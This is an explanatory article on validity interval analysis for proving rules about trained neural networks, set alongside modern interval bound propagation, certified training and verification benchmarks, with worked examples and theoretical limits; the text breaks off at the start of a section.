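# Validity interval analysis and modern bound propagation for neural networks

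## Trained networks, if-then rules and what it takes to prove one

Validity interval analysis is a method for proving if-then rules about a trained neural network. Sebastian Thrun, a computer scientist then at the University of Bonn, published it between 1993 and 1995; the best-known account is his conference paper *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. The method assigns an interval to the activation of every unit in the network, then tightens these intervals, forward from the inputs and backward from the outputs, until they contradict each other or stop changing. Thrun offered it as a tool for rule extraction, which aims to turn what a network has learned into statements that a person can read. Researchers in the younger field of neural network verification now prove statements of the same form about far larger networks, and many of their tools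 also carry bounds from layer to layer. Even if Thrun had the idea early, showing that his work influenced these later tools would require separate evidence.

### What a network computes

A feedforward neural network is a function made of simple units in layers. The units of the input layer hold the numbers that describe a case, such as joint angles or pixel values. Every unit in the later layers computes one number from the units before it, in two steps. It first forms its net input, a weighted sum plus a constant, and then passes the sum through a transfer function to get its activation:

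$$\mathrm{net}_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\,x_k + \theta_i, \qquad x_i = \sigma(\mathrm{net}_i).$$

Here $x_k$ is the activation of unit $k$ in the preceding layer, $w_{ik}$ is the weight on the connection from unit $k$ to unit $i$, $\theta_i$ is the bias of unit $i$, and $\sigma$ is the transfer function. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers.

Two transfer functions matter for what follows. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, was the usual choice in the early 1990s. It maps any net input to a value between 0 and 1. A net input of −2 gives about 0.12, 0 gives 0.5 and 2 gives about 0.88. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$. It turns negative net inputs into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

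Neither function ever decreases, so if a net input lies between two numbers, the activation lies between the function's values at those numbers, and there is no need to check the points in between. Thrun's algorithm relies on this property, and *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a survey of modern methods, assumes it throughout.

Training sets the weights and biases, usually by backpropagation, an algorithm that adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples. They are fixed after training, and anyone who has them can compute the output for any single input exactly. A classifier then converts the outputs into a class, for instance by picking the class whose output unit has the highest activation. It is hard to determine what the network does over a whole range of inputs at once.

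### Rules, and why testing points does not establish them

A rule is a statement of the form "for every input in region $R$, the output lies in region $S$". In the simplest case $R$ is a box, which is a region defined by one interval for each variable. With two variables, a box is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. A box is also called a "hyperrectangle" or, more loosely, a "hypercube". In Thrun's paper, $R$ is mostly a box and $S$ a single class, while Maire (2000), in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis*, uses boxes for both $R$ and $S$. Boxes suit rule extraction because they can be written as ordinary conditions, as in "if the first angle is between these two values and the second is below that one, then the arm is safe".

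The arm comes from Thrun's test case, in which a network predicts the position of a robot arm's tip from the arm's joint angles. The arm stands on a table, and a configuration is safe if the tip is at or above the table's surface. A rule of this kind describes the network, so it can be true of the network but false of the arm if the network has learned the arm's geometry badly.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that only one joint moves, from 0 to 90 degrees, and that a toy network with three hidden ReLU units gives the height of the tip in centimetres:

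$$y = 5 - 20\,\bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-40.2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-40.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-40.8)\bigr].$$

The rule to check is "for every $x$ between 0 and 90, $y \ge 0$". An engineer who tests all 91 whole degrees gets a height of exactly 5 each time, but the rule is false. At 40.5 degrees the first hidden unit's activation is 0.3 and the other two are 0, so $y = 5 - 6 = -1$, a centimetre below the table top. The output is negative only between 40.45 and 40.55 degrees. A test of a thousand random angles would miss that range about one time in three.

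A finer grid would catch this dip but miss a narrower one, and the odds of catching a dip get much worse when the network has more inputs. If the bad region were a tenth of a degree wide in each of five joint angles, it would fill about one part in 590 trillion of the input space. Sampling works well for estimating how often a network fails on inputs drawn from a known source, but it can't prove that a rule holds for every input.

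This toy network is contrived, but networks can also be trained to have failures that are this hard to find. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained image-style classifiers with two conflicting goals: to misclassify certain chosen points, and to resist the gradient-guided searches that people normally use to find misclassified points. They then discarded every chosen point that a stronger search could still find, which left 206 hidden failures in 26 networks. Because these networks were trained to hide failures, the count doesn't indicate how common such failures are in ordinary networks. It does show that a strong search can find no counterexample in a region where the rule is false.

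### Proved, refuted or undecided

A check of a rule can prove it, refute it or leave it undecided. A proof must cover every input in $R$, while a refutation needs only one counterexample, which is an input in $R$ whose output falls outside $S$. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simple example of a refutation. The function is $f(x) = x$, and the rule is that every $x$ within 0.1 of 1 gives an output of at least 1. The input 0.99 satisfies the condition but gives an output of 0.99, so the rule is false.

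Undecided results are common, and running out of time is only one cause. Finding the exact set of outputs that $R$ produces takes a lot of computation, so many methods compute a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain it. Suppose the true outputs run from 2 to 5 and the method computes the interval from 1 to 7. If the rule requires an output above 0, the method proves it, because the whole interval is above 0. If the rule requires an output above 1.5, the rule is still true, but the method can't prove it, because the part of the interval between 1 and 1.5 might contain real outputs.

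A method is sound if it never accepts a false rule, and complete if it decides every rule, true or false, given enough time. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a slightly different definition, which also requires a sound method to produce only genuine counterexamples. A program that answers "undecided" to every rule is sound, so the usefulness of a sound method depends on how many true rules it proves. Complete methods can be slow because the general problem is NP-hard, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. All the methods that Liu and colleagues survey are sound, but only some are complete. Validity interval analysis is sound but incomplete.

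These are properties of a method, and a program that implements the method may lack them. Zhou and colleagues write that at a 2023 competition the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in one set of problems, but that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of trouble with an external solver. They then found bugs in Marabou and two other leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, by testing them on problems with planted counterexamples.

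### What verification means today

Neural network verification means checking whether a stated property holds for all inputs in a given region. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes each problem in the field's yearly competition as a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gets no points for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

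The problems range widely in size. One set, ACAS Xu, concerns collision detection and uses networks with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters (weights and biases). Another uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters and lets up to 150,528 pixel values vary. Size is still the main obstacle, and networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

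Researchers most often study local robustness, which means that the network's class for a correctly classified input stays the same when every variable moves by at most some small amount $\varepsilon$. The allowed inputs form a box with equal sides, so local robustness is a rule in the sense above. Other problems in the competition look even more like the rules of the 1990s. The aerospace company Collins supplied networks that predict the remaining useful life of a mechanical part, and some of the properties to check are if-then statements that require the prediction to fall in a given range whenever the inputs fall in theirs.

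In practice, verifiers look for an input in the region that breaks the property. If they can show that none exists, the property holds. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) sets out both this question and the original one, whether every input in the region satisfies the property. Thrun's procedure works similarly, by assuming that the output is wrong and looking for a contradiction.

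Even a counterexample needs careful checking, because rounding can make an input very near the boundary break the property in one program and satisfy it in another. Earlier editions of the competition allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues explain that loosening the conditions changes the problem, so one tool could prove the original property while another "refuted" the loosened one, and both would count as right. In 2026 the submitted input had to satisfy its condition exactly. If the output met its conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use the result against a tool that had claimed a proof.

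### Rule extraction in the early 1990s

The researchers who first sought rules from neural networks mostly wanted to understand networks that predicted well but that nobody could read, rather than to prove guarantees about them. Mark Craven, whose doctoral thesis surveys the work of those years, defined the task as producing a description of a trained network that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". By that definition, a readable rule can be a success even if it is slightly wrong about the network. According to *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), the first method appeared in 1988 and many more followed in the 1990s.

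Exact rules can be found for a single unit with true-or-false inputs. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, works through a unit with five such inputs, coded as 1 and 0. The weights on $x_1$ to $x_5$ are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, the bias is −9, and the unit is on when its net input is above zero. Take the rule "if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true and $x_5$ is false, the unit is on". With the bias, the three inputs named in the rule give 6 + 4 + 0 − 9 = 1. Of the other two inputs, $x_3$ can add 0 or 4 and $x_4$ adds nothing. The net input is therefore either 1 or 5, so the unit is on in every case the rule covers. Without the condition on $x_5$, the net input could drop to −3, and the rule would be false.

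Hidden layers make rule extraction harder because hidden units can take values between true and false. The common answer was to treat every hidden and output unit as if its inputs were all true or false, extract rules for each unit from its incoming weights, and chain the rules together. This works only if the hidden units behave like true-or-false inputs to the next layer. Towell and Shavlik (1993) write in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that most extraction methods assume every unit has an activation near one or near zero. Under that assumption, a connection carries either its full weight or nothing, and extraction becomes a search for sets of incoming connections that together outweigh the bias.

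When the assumption fails, the rules can be wrong. Suppose an output unit has a bias of −5 and receives input from two hidden units, each with a weight of 4. If both hidden units have activations of 0.6, a method that rounds them to "on" computes 4 + 4 − 5 = 3 and predicts that the output unit is on. The real net input is 2.4 + 2.4 − 5 = −0.2. Towell and Shavlik warn that extracted rules will miss some cases and wrongly include others, mainly because the many small weights that the rules leave out add up.

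One remedy was to train networks so that the assumption would hold. Craven describes a method by Blasig that pushes weights toward −6, 0 or 6 during training. Another, by McMillan and colleagues, periodically adjusts the weights to match templates that each represent a symbolic rule. Towell and Shavlik started from networks built out of existing rules, because the weights in such networks tend to stay in tidy groups. Craven objects that a specially trained network is a different learner from an ordinary one, which seems right. If the ordinary network predicts better, people would want to use it, and rules from the special network would not explain it.

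Thrun wanted to extract rules from ordinary networks, where hidden representations are typically distributed. A recognisable feature corresponds to a pattern across many hidden units, and each unit takes part in several patterns, so a rule about one unit doesn't describe anything recognisable. Thrun rejected the suggestion that people should design networks for rule extraction, because it would exclude most existing networks, which had hardly ever been designed that way, and discourage the distributed representations that many researchers credited for networks' ability to generalise. He instead analysed the network as a whole, using rules that relate inputs directly to outputs, so that the hidden units need no individual meaning.

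Validity interval analysis was not the first method to test rules against a whole network, but the methods differed in what they could guarantee. Saito and Nakano's 1988 method, as Craven describes it, ran the network on just two inputs for each candidate rule. The first input switched on only the features that the rule required. The second also switched on the features that the rule forbade. The method accepted the rule if the network put the first input in the class and the second outside it. Craven shows that, because this tests only individual points, it can accept a rule that leaves out a necessary condition. Gallant's 1993 procedure used intervals instead of trial inputs. It let each input that the rule left open take every allowed value, and computed the range of activations that could result, layer by layer. It accepted only true rules, though it missed some of the most general ones.

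## Propagating intervals forward

Gallant's 1993 rule test and the image classifiers now trained for provable robustness rely on the same calculation. The calculation takes an interval for every unit in one layer and returns an interval for every unit in the next. Repeating it layer by layer turns a box of inputs into an interval for each output. If the output intervals lie entirely inside the region that a rule requires, the rule is true.

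### The forward step

If the activation of each unit $k$ in a layer lies between $l_k$ and $u_k$, the smallest possible net input of a unit in the next layer comes from using $l_k$ wherever the weight is positive and $u_k$ wherever it is negative. The largest comes from the opposite choice.

The same step works for a whole layer at once. Let $W$ be the matrix of weights, with one row for each unit in the next layer. Let $W^+$ be a copy of $W$ with zeros in place of its negative entries, and $W^-$ a copy with zeros in place of its positive entries. With the biases in a vector $\theta$,

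$$W^+ l + W^- u + \theta \;\le\; \mathrm{net} \;\le\; W^+ u + W^- l + \theta.$$

The transfer function never decreases, so applying it to these two endpoints gives the endpoints for the activation.

The five-input unit from Craven's thesis has weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. The rule fixes $x_1$ and $x_2$ at 1 and $x_5$ at 0, so only $x_3$ and $x_4$ can vary, each from 0 to 1. The formula gives bounds of 1 and 5 on the net input, the same as before. If the unit uses the logistic function, its activation lies between about 0.73 and 0.99, and these bounds go forward to the next layer.

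An equivalent form describes each interval by its centre $\mu = (l+u)/2$ and its radius $r = (u-l)/2$:

$$\mu_{\mathrm{net}} = W\mu + \theta, \qquad r_{\mathrm{net}} = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. The two forms agree because $W = W^+ + W^-$ and $|W| = W^+ - W^-$. For Craven's unit the centre is 3 and the radius is 2, which again gives the interval from 1 to 5. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use this form because it needs two matrix multiplications per layer instead of four. It also shows something that the first form hides: the radii are multiplied by absolute values, so uncertainty from different inputs always adds up and never cancels.

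Gallant's test shows that none of this needed deep learning. Interval arithmetic is older still, and Ramon Moore's book *Interval Analysis* dates from 1966. In 2009 de Weerdt and colleagues used interval analysis to find the extreme outputs of a network over a region of inputs. The method is now called interval bound propagation (IBP), and Gowal and colleagues describe it as derived from interval arithmetic. Researchers who start from interval arithmetic will arrive at these formulas independently, so the match between Gallant's calculation and IBP is not evidence that one influenced the other.

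### The dependency problem

The bounds for a single unit are exact if the activations feeding it can take every combination of values in their intervals. Hidden units' activations usually can't, because they all depend on the same inputs.

A very small network is enough to show the damage. It has one input $x$ between 0 and 1, two hidden units that both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the output

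$$y = h_1 - h_2 + 0.1.$$

The hidden activations are always equal, so the output is always 0.1 and the rule "for every $x$ between 0 and 1, $y > 0$" is true. The forward step gives both $h_1$ and $h_2$ the interval from 0 to 1, which is correct for each one separately. It then bounds $y$ below by 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9 and above by 1 − 0 + 0.1 = 1.1. An output of −0.9 would require $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$, so $x$ would have to be 0 and 1 at the same time. The method leaves the rule undecided because it doesn't use the fact that the two activations are always equal.

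This is the dependency problem, in which interval methods lose precision because they treat related quantities as if they could vary independently. A test like Gallant's can therefore be sound and still miss true rules. It computes each unit's interval correctly, but the resulting box of hidden activations contains combinations that no input produces.

Cutting the input into pieces tightens the bound because narrower intervals allow fewer impossible combinations. If $n$ equal pieces cover the range from 0 to 1, each has width $1/n$, and the lower bound on $y$ within a piece is $0.1 - 1/n$. Ten pieces give a bound of exactly 0, which is not enough to prove $y > 0$. Eleven pieces give about 0.009, which proves the rule.

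The number of boxes needed rises steeply with the number of inputs. Suppose a network has five inputs, each with its own pair of identical hidden units, and the output is the sum of the differences within the five pairs, plus 0.1. The output is still always 0.1, but the interval widths of the five differences add up, so each input needs 51 pieces. Proving that the output is positive then takes $51^5$ boxes, or about 345 million. Modern verifiers use branch and bound to choose cuts more carefully, and usually replace plain intervals with linear bounds.

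The looseness depends on how the weights compute the function, not only on the function itself. A network that ignored $x$ and output 0.1 from its bias would behave identically, and the forward step would bound it exactly. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a less trivial example, with two ReLU networks that compute the same function. The function's true range over inputs from 0 to 1 is also 0 to 1. Interval propagation finds that range for one network but returns 0 to 1.5 for the other.

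Better weights can narrow the output interval of a network built as one non-decreasing function minus another, but only down to an exact limit. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, bound such a network by evaluating the two functions at opposite corners of the input box. They prove that the resulting interval can't be narrower than the network function's total variation, which is the sum of its rises and falls along a path through the box on which no input decreases. They also prove that some pair of non-decreasing functions reaches this limit.

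Their example is $f(x) = 1 - |x-1|$ for $x$ between 0 and 2. It rises by 1 and falls by 1, so the lower limit on the interval's width is 2, although the true range has a width of only 1. Writing $f$ as $x - 2\max(x-1, 0)$ gives an interval of width 4, while writing it as $\min(x,1) - \max(x-1,0)$ reaches the limit of 2. Similarly, the difference network's constant output has a total variation of 0, but its weights produce an interval of width 2.

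### Training a network to have tight bounds

If different weights can compute nearly the same function with much tighter bounds, training can search for those weights. Gowal and colleagues showed that this works well with plain intervals. Bounding a whole box takes about as much computation as running the network on two inputs. The endpoints come from ordinary matrix products and transfer functions, so training can use backpropagation to compute how each weight affects them and adjust the weights to improve them.

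Their method takes a training image, lets every pixel vary by up to $\varepsilon$, and propagates the intervals to the output scores, of which there is one per class. It then assembles the worst combination that the intervals allow, with the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others. If the correct class still has the highest score, the network provably classifies every image in the box correctly. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

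$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y_{\mathrm{true}}) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\varepsilon), y_{\mathrm{true}}).$$

Here $z$ is the vector of scores for the original image, $\hat z(\varepsilon)$ is the worst-case vector and $y_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the correct class. The function $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct class too little probability. The number $\kappa$ sets the balance between fitting the data and tightening the bounds.

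Using this loss at full strength from the start makes training unstable. Gowal and colleagues begin with $\kappa = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, which is ordinary training, then slowly lower $\kappa$ to 1/2 and raise $\varepsilon$ to its target.

They also remove one source of dependency. Suppose the score of a wrong class is $h$ and the score of the correct class is $h + 0.1$, with $h$ between 0 and 1. Bounding the scores separately allows the wrong class to lead by up to 0.9, but bounding their difference cancels $h$ and shows that the wrong class always trails by 0.1. The last layer only forms weighted sums, so the difference is also a weighted sum and takes no extra work to bound. This does not remove dependencies in earlier layers, such as the one in the difference network.

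The 2018 results clearly improved on the previous best verified error rates. Verified error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that the verifier can't prove safe. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 19.32% to 8.05% at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it fell from 78.22% to 67.96% at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Training was also fast. One pass through MNIST took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a competing method with tighter bounds.

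The more telling result is how little precision the intervals lost on networks trained this way. Gowal and colleagues computed the verified error rates above with an exact solver, which had ten minutes per image, plus a fallback that needed less computation. For the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, intervals alone gave a verified error rate of 68.44%, less than half a percentage point worse than the solver's. The gap was larger at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, where intervals gave 55.88% and the solver 49.98%.

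*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures this adaptation by tightness, which is the width of the smallest box around the true outputs divided by the width of the box from layer-by-layer propagation. A tightness of 1 means that propagation adds no extra width. The difference network has a tightness of 0.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Researchers now call this approach certified training and usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. The strongest recent methods combine interval bounds with adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst altered images that a search can find. This combination no longer gives a guaranteed bound on the loss, but the final certificates remain valid because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

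In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) extend this recipe with AD-CERT, which trains the network partly to imitate an adversarially trained teacher and partly to have tight interval bounds. The table shows their comparison with well-tuned plain IBP, giving ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, both in percent. TinyImageNet is a harder set of photographs in 200 classes.

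| Images | $\varepsilon$ | Plain IBP | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.25 / 98.53 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.85 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

The 2018 result for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 corresponds to a certified accuracy of 32.04%. Eight years of work have added less than four percentage points for ReLU networks, and plain IBP with better tuning achieves most of that gain. SortNet, a network design whose outputs can't change by more than its inputs do, reaches 40.39% on the same test. At the smaller radius of 2/255, however, the newer methods do much better than plain IBP.

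Even these figures are probably somewhat too high. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that researchers commonly tune their settings on the same test images they report results on. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method they tested on CIFAR-10 did worse. They also found that plain IBP is still among the best choices at 8/255 for anyone who puts ordinary accuracy first.

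Whether a verifier can prove a network robust depends heavily on the network's weights. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained pairs of teacher and student networks with the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher withstood a strong suite of attacks on 73.26% of test images and the student on 70.71%. On the first 500 images, the verifier could prove robustness for only 1.2% with the teacher, but 64.4% with the student. The teacher may well be robust on most of the images where it withstood the attacks, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable time.

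Craven's objection to specially trained networks only partly applies to certified training, because the network whose properties can be proved is the one people would deploy. Certified training still lowers accuracy. De Palma's student network classified 81.55% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 88.23% for its teacher.

### Why loose bounds often train better

Training with plain intervals usually produces networks with higher certified accuracy than training with tighter bounds, even though tighter bounds exaggerate the worst case less. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) proves that if one method always gives tighter bounds than another, the best network it could certify is at least as robust as the best network for the looser method. In the paper's experiments, however, training with hBox, which is strictly tighter than IBP, gave worse certified robustness than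 training with IBP.

The theorem assumes a perfect search for the best weights, but real training changes the weights in small steps that each reduce the loss a little. Interval endpoints change continuously with the weights. Tighter methods often choose between several bounding shapes for each unit, so a tiny change in the weights can switch the choice and make the loss jump. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) attributes the paradox to these jumps, other roughness in the loss, and a sensitivity to small changes so high that the loss probably has many poor local minima. Its remedy is to smooth the loss. On this account, loose bounds have no advantage in themselves, and a better training method could reverse the result. After training, the weights are fixed and smoothness no longer matters, so verifiers do better with tighter bounds.

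### How far intervals can go

Whether certified training could ever match the accuracy of ordinary training depends partly on which functions have networks with tight interval bounds. Baader and colleagues proved that for any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a ReLU network on which interval propagation gives the minimum and maximum of $f$ over every box in the set to within $\delta$.

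The proof builds the network from thin horizontal slices of $f$. For each slice, a small network outputs 0 where $f$ is below the slice and 1 where $f$ is above it. A clipping step keeps the interval for each slice between 0 and 1, so errors inside a slice can't grow beyond its height. For a given box, the network handles most slices exactly, and only two slices near each end of the true range can add unnecessary width. The slices are thin, so the total error stays below $\delta$.

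The theorem guarantees that such a network exists, but it provides no practical way to train one and no limit on its size. The construction places its building blocks on a grid over the input space, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that intervals also have a hard limit, using only three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 are labelled negative and 0 is labelled positive. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier would be robust around each of them at every radius below 1. The function $f(x) = 1 - |x|$ achieves this, and a network can compute it as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Over the inputs from $-r$ to $r$, its true minimum is $1 - r$, which is positive for every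 $r$ below 1. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of only $1 - 2r$, because it assumes both ReLU units can equal $r$ at once, so it proves robustness only for $r$ below 0.5.

Other weights can do better, but no ReLU network can make intervals succeed at every radius below 1. Any perfect classifier for these points must output exactly 0 at −1 and at 1, where its sign changes. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two inputs, some interval strictly between them produces bounds that include that output. Here, some interval strictly between −1 and 1 must produce bounds that include 0. That interval lies within some radius below 1 of the point 0, so intervals fail at that radius. Mirman and colleagues state that their theorems extend to bounded non-decreasing transfer functions, which include the logistic function used in Thrun's time.

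A second theorem applies even when there is a gap between the regions to be proved. It covers networks with one hidden layer and points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. For a radius $\alpha$ of at most 1, interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust on $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more points, which is 9 points for a radius of 0.5. The function must turn at each change of label, and hidden units that turn it stay active for all the points further along. Their slopes can cancel in the function, but their interval widths add up. Deeper networks can avoid this by clipping the accumulated width in a later layer, as in Baader and colleagues' construction.

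The positive and negative results are compatible. For any single radius below 1, $f(x) = 1 - |x|$ stays a fixed distance from 0 within the regions to be proved, so a small enough $\delta$ gives a network that intervals can verify. As the radius approaches 1, $\delta$ has to shrink, and no single network works for every radius below 1. The three-point theorem seems too weak to explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, although Mirman and colleagues present it as an explanation. Image benchmarks use one fixed radius, and if a continuous function can classify the images robustly with some margin at that radius, Baader and colleagues' theorem gives a deep network that intervals can verify. The size of that network and the difficulty of finding it by training are more likely obstacles.

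## Propagating intervals in both directions: the validity interval algorithm

Forward propagation computes output bounds from a rule's condition on the inputs and uses the rule's conclusion only in the final comparison. Validity interval analysis includes an assumption about the output from the start. An interval on an output unit restricts the hidden units that feed it, and those in turn restrict the inputs. The method can therefore prove the rule about the difference network without splitting the input range, whereas forward propagation leaves the rule undecided.

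Thrun assigns each unit a validity interval, within which the unit's activation must lie. A set of these intervals is consistent if at least one run of the network satisfies all of them. The algorithm removes only values that can't occur given the other intervals, so if any interval becomes empty, the original set is inconsistent.

### The constraints in one weight layer

A layer of weights connects a set $P$ of predecessors to a set $S$ of successors. Every unit $j$ starts with an interval $[a_j, b_j]$. For a logistic unit the default is $[0, 1]$, which adds no information because the activation always lies in that range. Thrun assumes full connections between neighbouring layers for simplicity. He notes that the method also applies to networks with missing or layer-skipping connections, and to recurrent networks, which he did not examine.

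The algorithm narrows intervals by linear programming (LP), which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. The transfer function is not linear, so it has to go. Because it never decreases, an interval on a successor's activation corresponds to an interval on its net input, which Thrun finds with the inverse function:

$$[a'_i, b'_i] = \sigma^{-1}([a_i, b_i]).$$

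The inverse of the logistic function is $\sigma^{-1}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which goes to minus infinity as $x$ approaches 0 and plus infinity as $x$ approaches 1. An activation between 0.12 and 0.88 means a net input between about −2 and 2. An activation of at most 0.5 means a net input of at most 0, with no lower limit.

ReLU units came into common use later, but the same step works for them with one adjustment. Every negative net input gives an activation of 0, so the inverse of $[0, b]$ is every net input up to $b$. If the lower end $a$ is positive, the inverse of $[a, b]$ is $[a, b]$ itself. The default interval for a ReLU unit is $[0, \infty)$, which again puts no limit on the net input.

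The constraints on the layer are now all linear in the predecessors' activations:

$$a_k \le x_k \le b_k \quad (k \in P), \qquad a'_i \le \sum_{k \in P} w_{ik}x_k + \theta_i \le b'_i \quad (i \in S).$$

In the forward phase, the algorithm solves two LPs for each successor to find the smallest and largest net inputs that these constraints allow. It applies the transfer function to both values and replaces either end of the successor's current interval if the new value is tighter. In the backward phase, it solves two LPs for each predecessor to find the smallest and largest $x_k$ under the same constraints, and updates the predecessor's interval in the same way. Thrun solved all of these LPs with the simplex algorithm, which moves from corner to corner of the allowed region until no neighbouring corner gives a better value.

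A layer with $|P|$ predecessors and $|S|$ successors needs $2|S| + 2|P|$ LPs per sweep, each with $|P|$ variables. A network with five inputs, five hidden units and four outputs, about the size of the one in Thrun's robot-arm experiment, needs only 20 LPs for its first weight layer and 18 for its second. A layer that connects the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image to 1,000 hidden units needs 8,144 LPs with 3,072 variables each, whereas IBP needs two matrix products.

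### What the linear programs add to forward propagation

If the successors' intervals do not limit their net inputs, the only constraints are the predecessors' intervals. The LPs then give the same bounds as the IBP formula, so the first forward phase through the hidden layers is exactly IBP. Mirman and colleagues call IBP "interval analysis", which is easy to confuse with validity interval analysis, but IBP propagates intervals only forward.

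When the inputs are confined to a box and the outputs are unconstrained, the forward phase computes the IBP intervals for every layer. The backward phase then changes nothing, because every combination of predecessor activations already gives net inputs inside the successors' intervals. The linear programs therefore produce the same bounds as IBP but take much more computation. The algorithm can improve on IBP only with a further constraint, which in a rule check is the assumption that the rule's conclusion is false.

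The backward phase has a simple formula when only one successor has a constraint. Let its net input be at most $b'_i$, and let $m_i$ be the lowest net input that the predecessors' intervals allow, as IBP computes it. The difference $b'_i - m_i$ is the slack, the amount by which the net input can rise above its minimum. To find how far a single activation $x_k$ can move, leave every other predecessor at the end of its interval that gives the minimum, and let $x_k$ use up all the slack:

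$$x_k \le a_k + \frac{b'_i - m_i}{w_{ik}} \;\text{ if } w_{ik} > 0, \qquad x_k \ge b_k - \frac{b'_i - m_i}{|w_{ik}|} \;\text{ if } w_{ik} < 0.$$

A negative slack is a contradiction, because the net input can't get as low as the constraint requires. The backward phase narrows the interval of $x_k$ only if the slack is smaller than $|w_{ik}|(b_k - a_k)$, the most that $x_k$ alone can change the net input. A lower limit on the net input gives symmetric formulas.

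We can test the algorithm on Craven's five-input unit, which has weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. The rule "if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true, the unit is on" is false for this unit. To test the rule, we assume that the unit is off, so its net input is at most 0. With $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and the other inputs free, the lowest net input is 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3, so the slack is 3. The formula gives $x_3 \le 3/4$ and $x_5 \ge 1 - 3/4 = 1/4$. Since the inputs are either 0 or 1, any counterexample must have $x_3 = 0$ and $x_5 = 1$, and the unit is off for those values. Adding the condition that $x_5$ is false raises the lowest net input to 1 and changes the slack to −1. The unit therefore cannot be off, which proves the corrected rule.

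When several successors are constrained, the LPs can give tighter bounds than applying this formula to each successor in turn, because they use all the constraints together. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and two successors have net inputs $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 2x_2$. If the first net input is at most 0.5, the formula limits each predecessor to at most 0.5, and IBP from those intervals gives an upper bound of 1.5 for the second net input. The LP gives 1, because the constraint $x_1 + x_2 \le 0.5$ excludes the corner where both predecessors equal 0.5.

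Craven points out that the method accepts any linear constraint on the inputs or outputs, not just intervals, and gives the example of rules that require at least $m$ of $n$ conditions to hold. "At least two of $x_1$, not-$x_2$ and $x_3$" becomes $x_1 + (1 - x_2) + x_3 \ge 2$. The LPs also allow fractional values of the inputs, which may reduce precision but can't make a false rule pass.

### Several layers, and why no real run is lost

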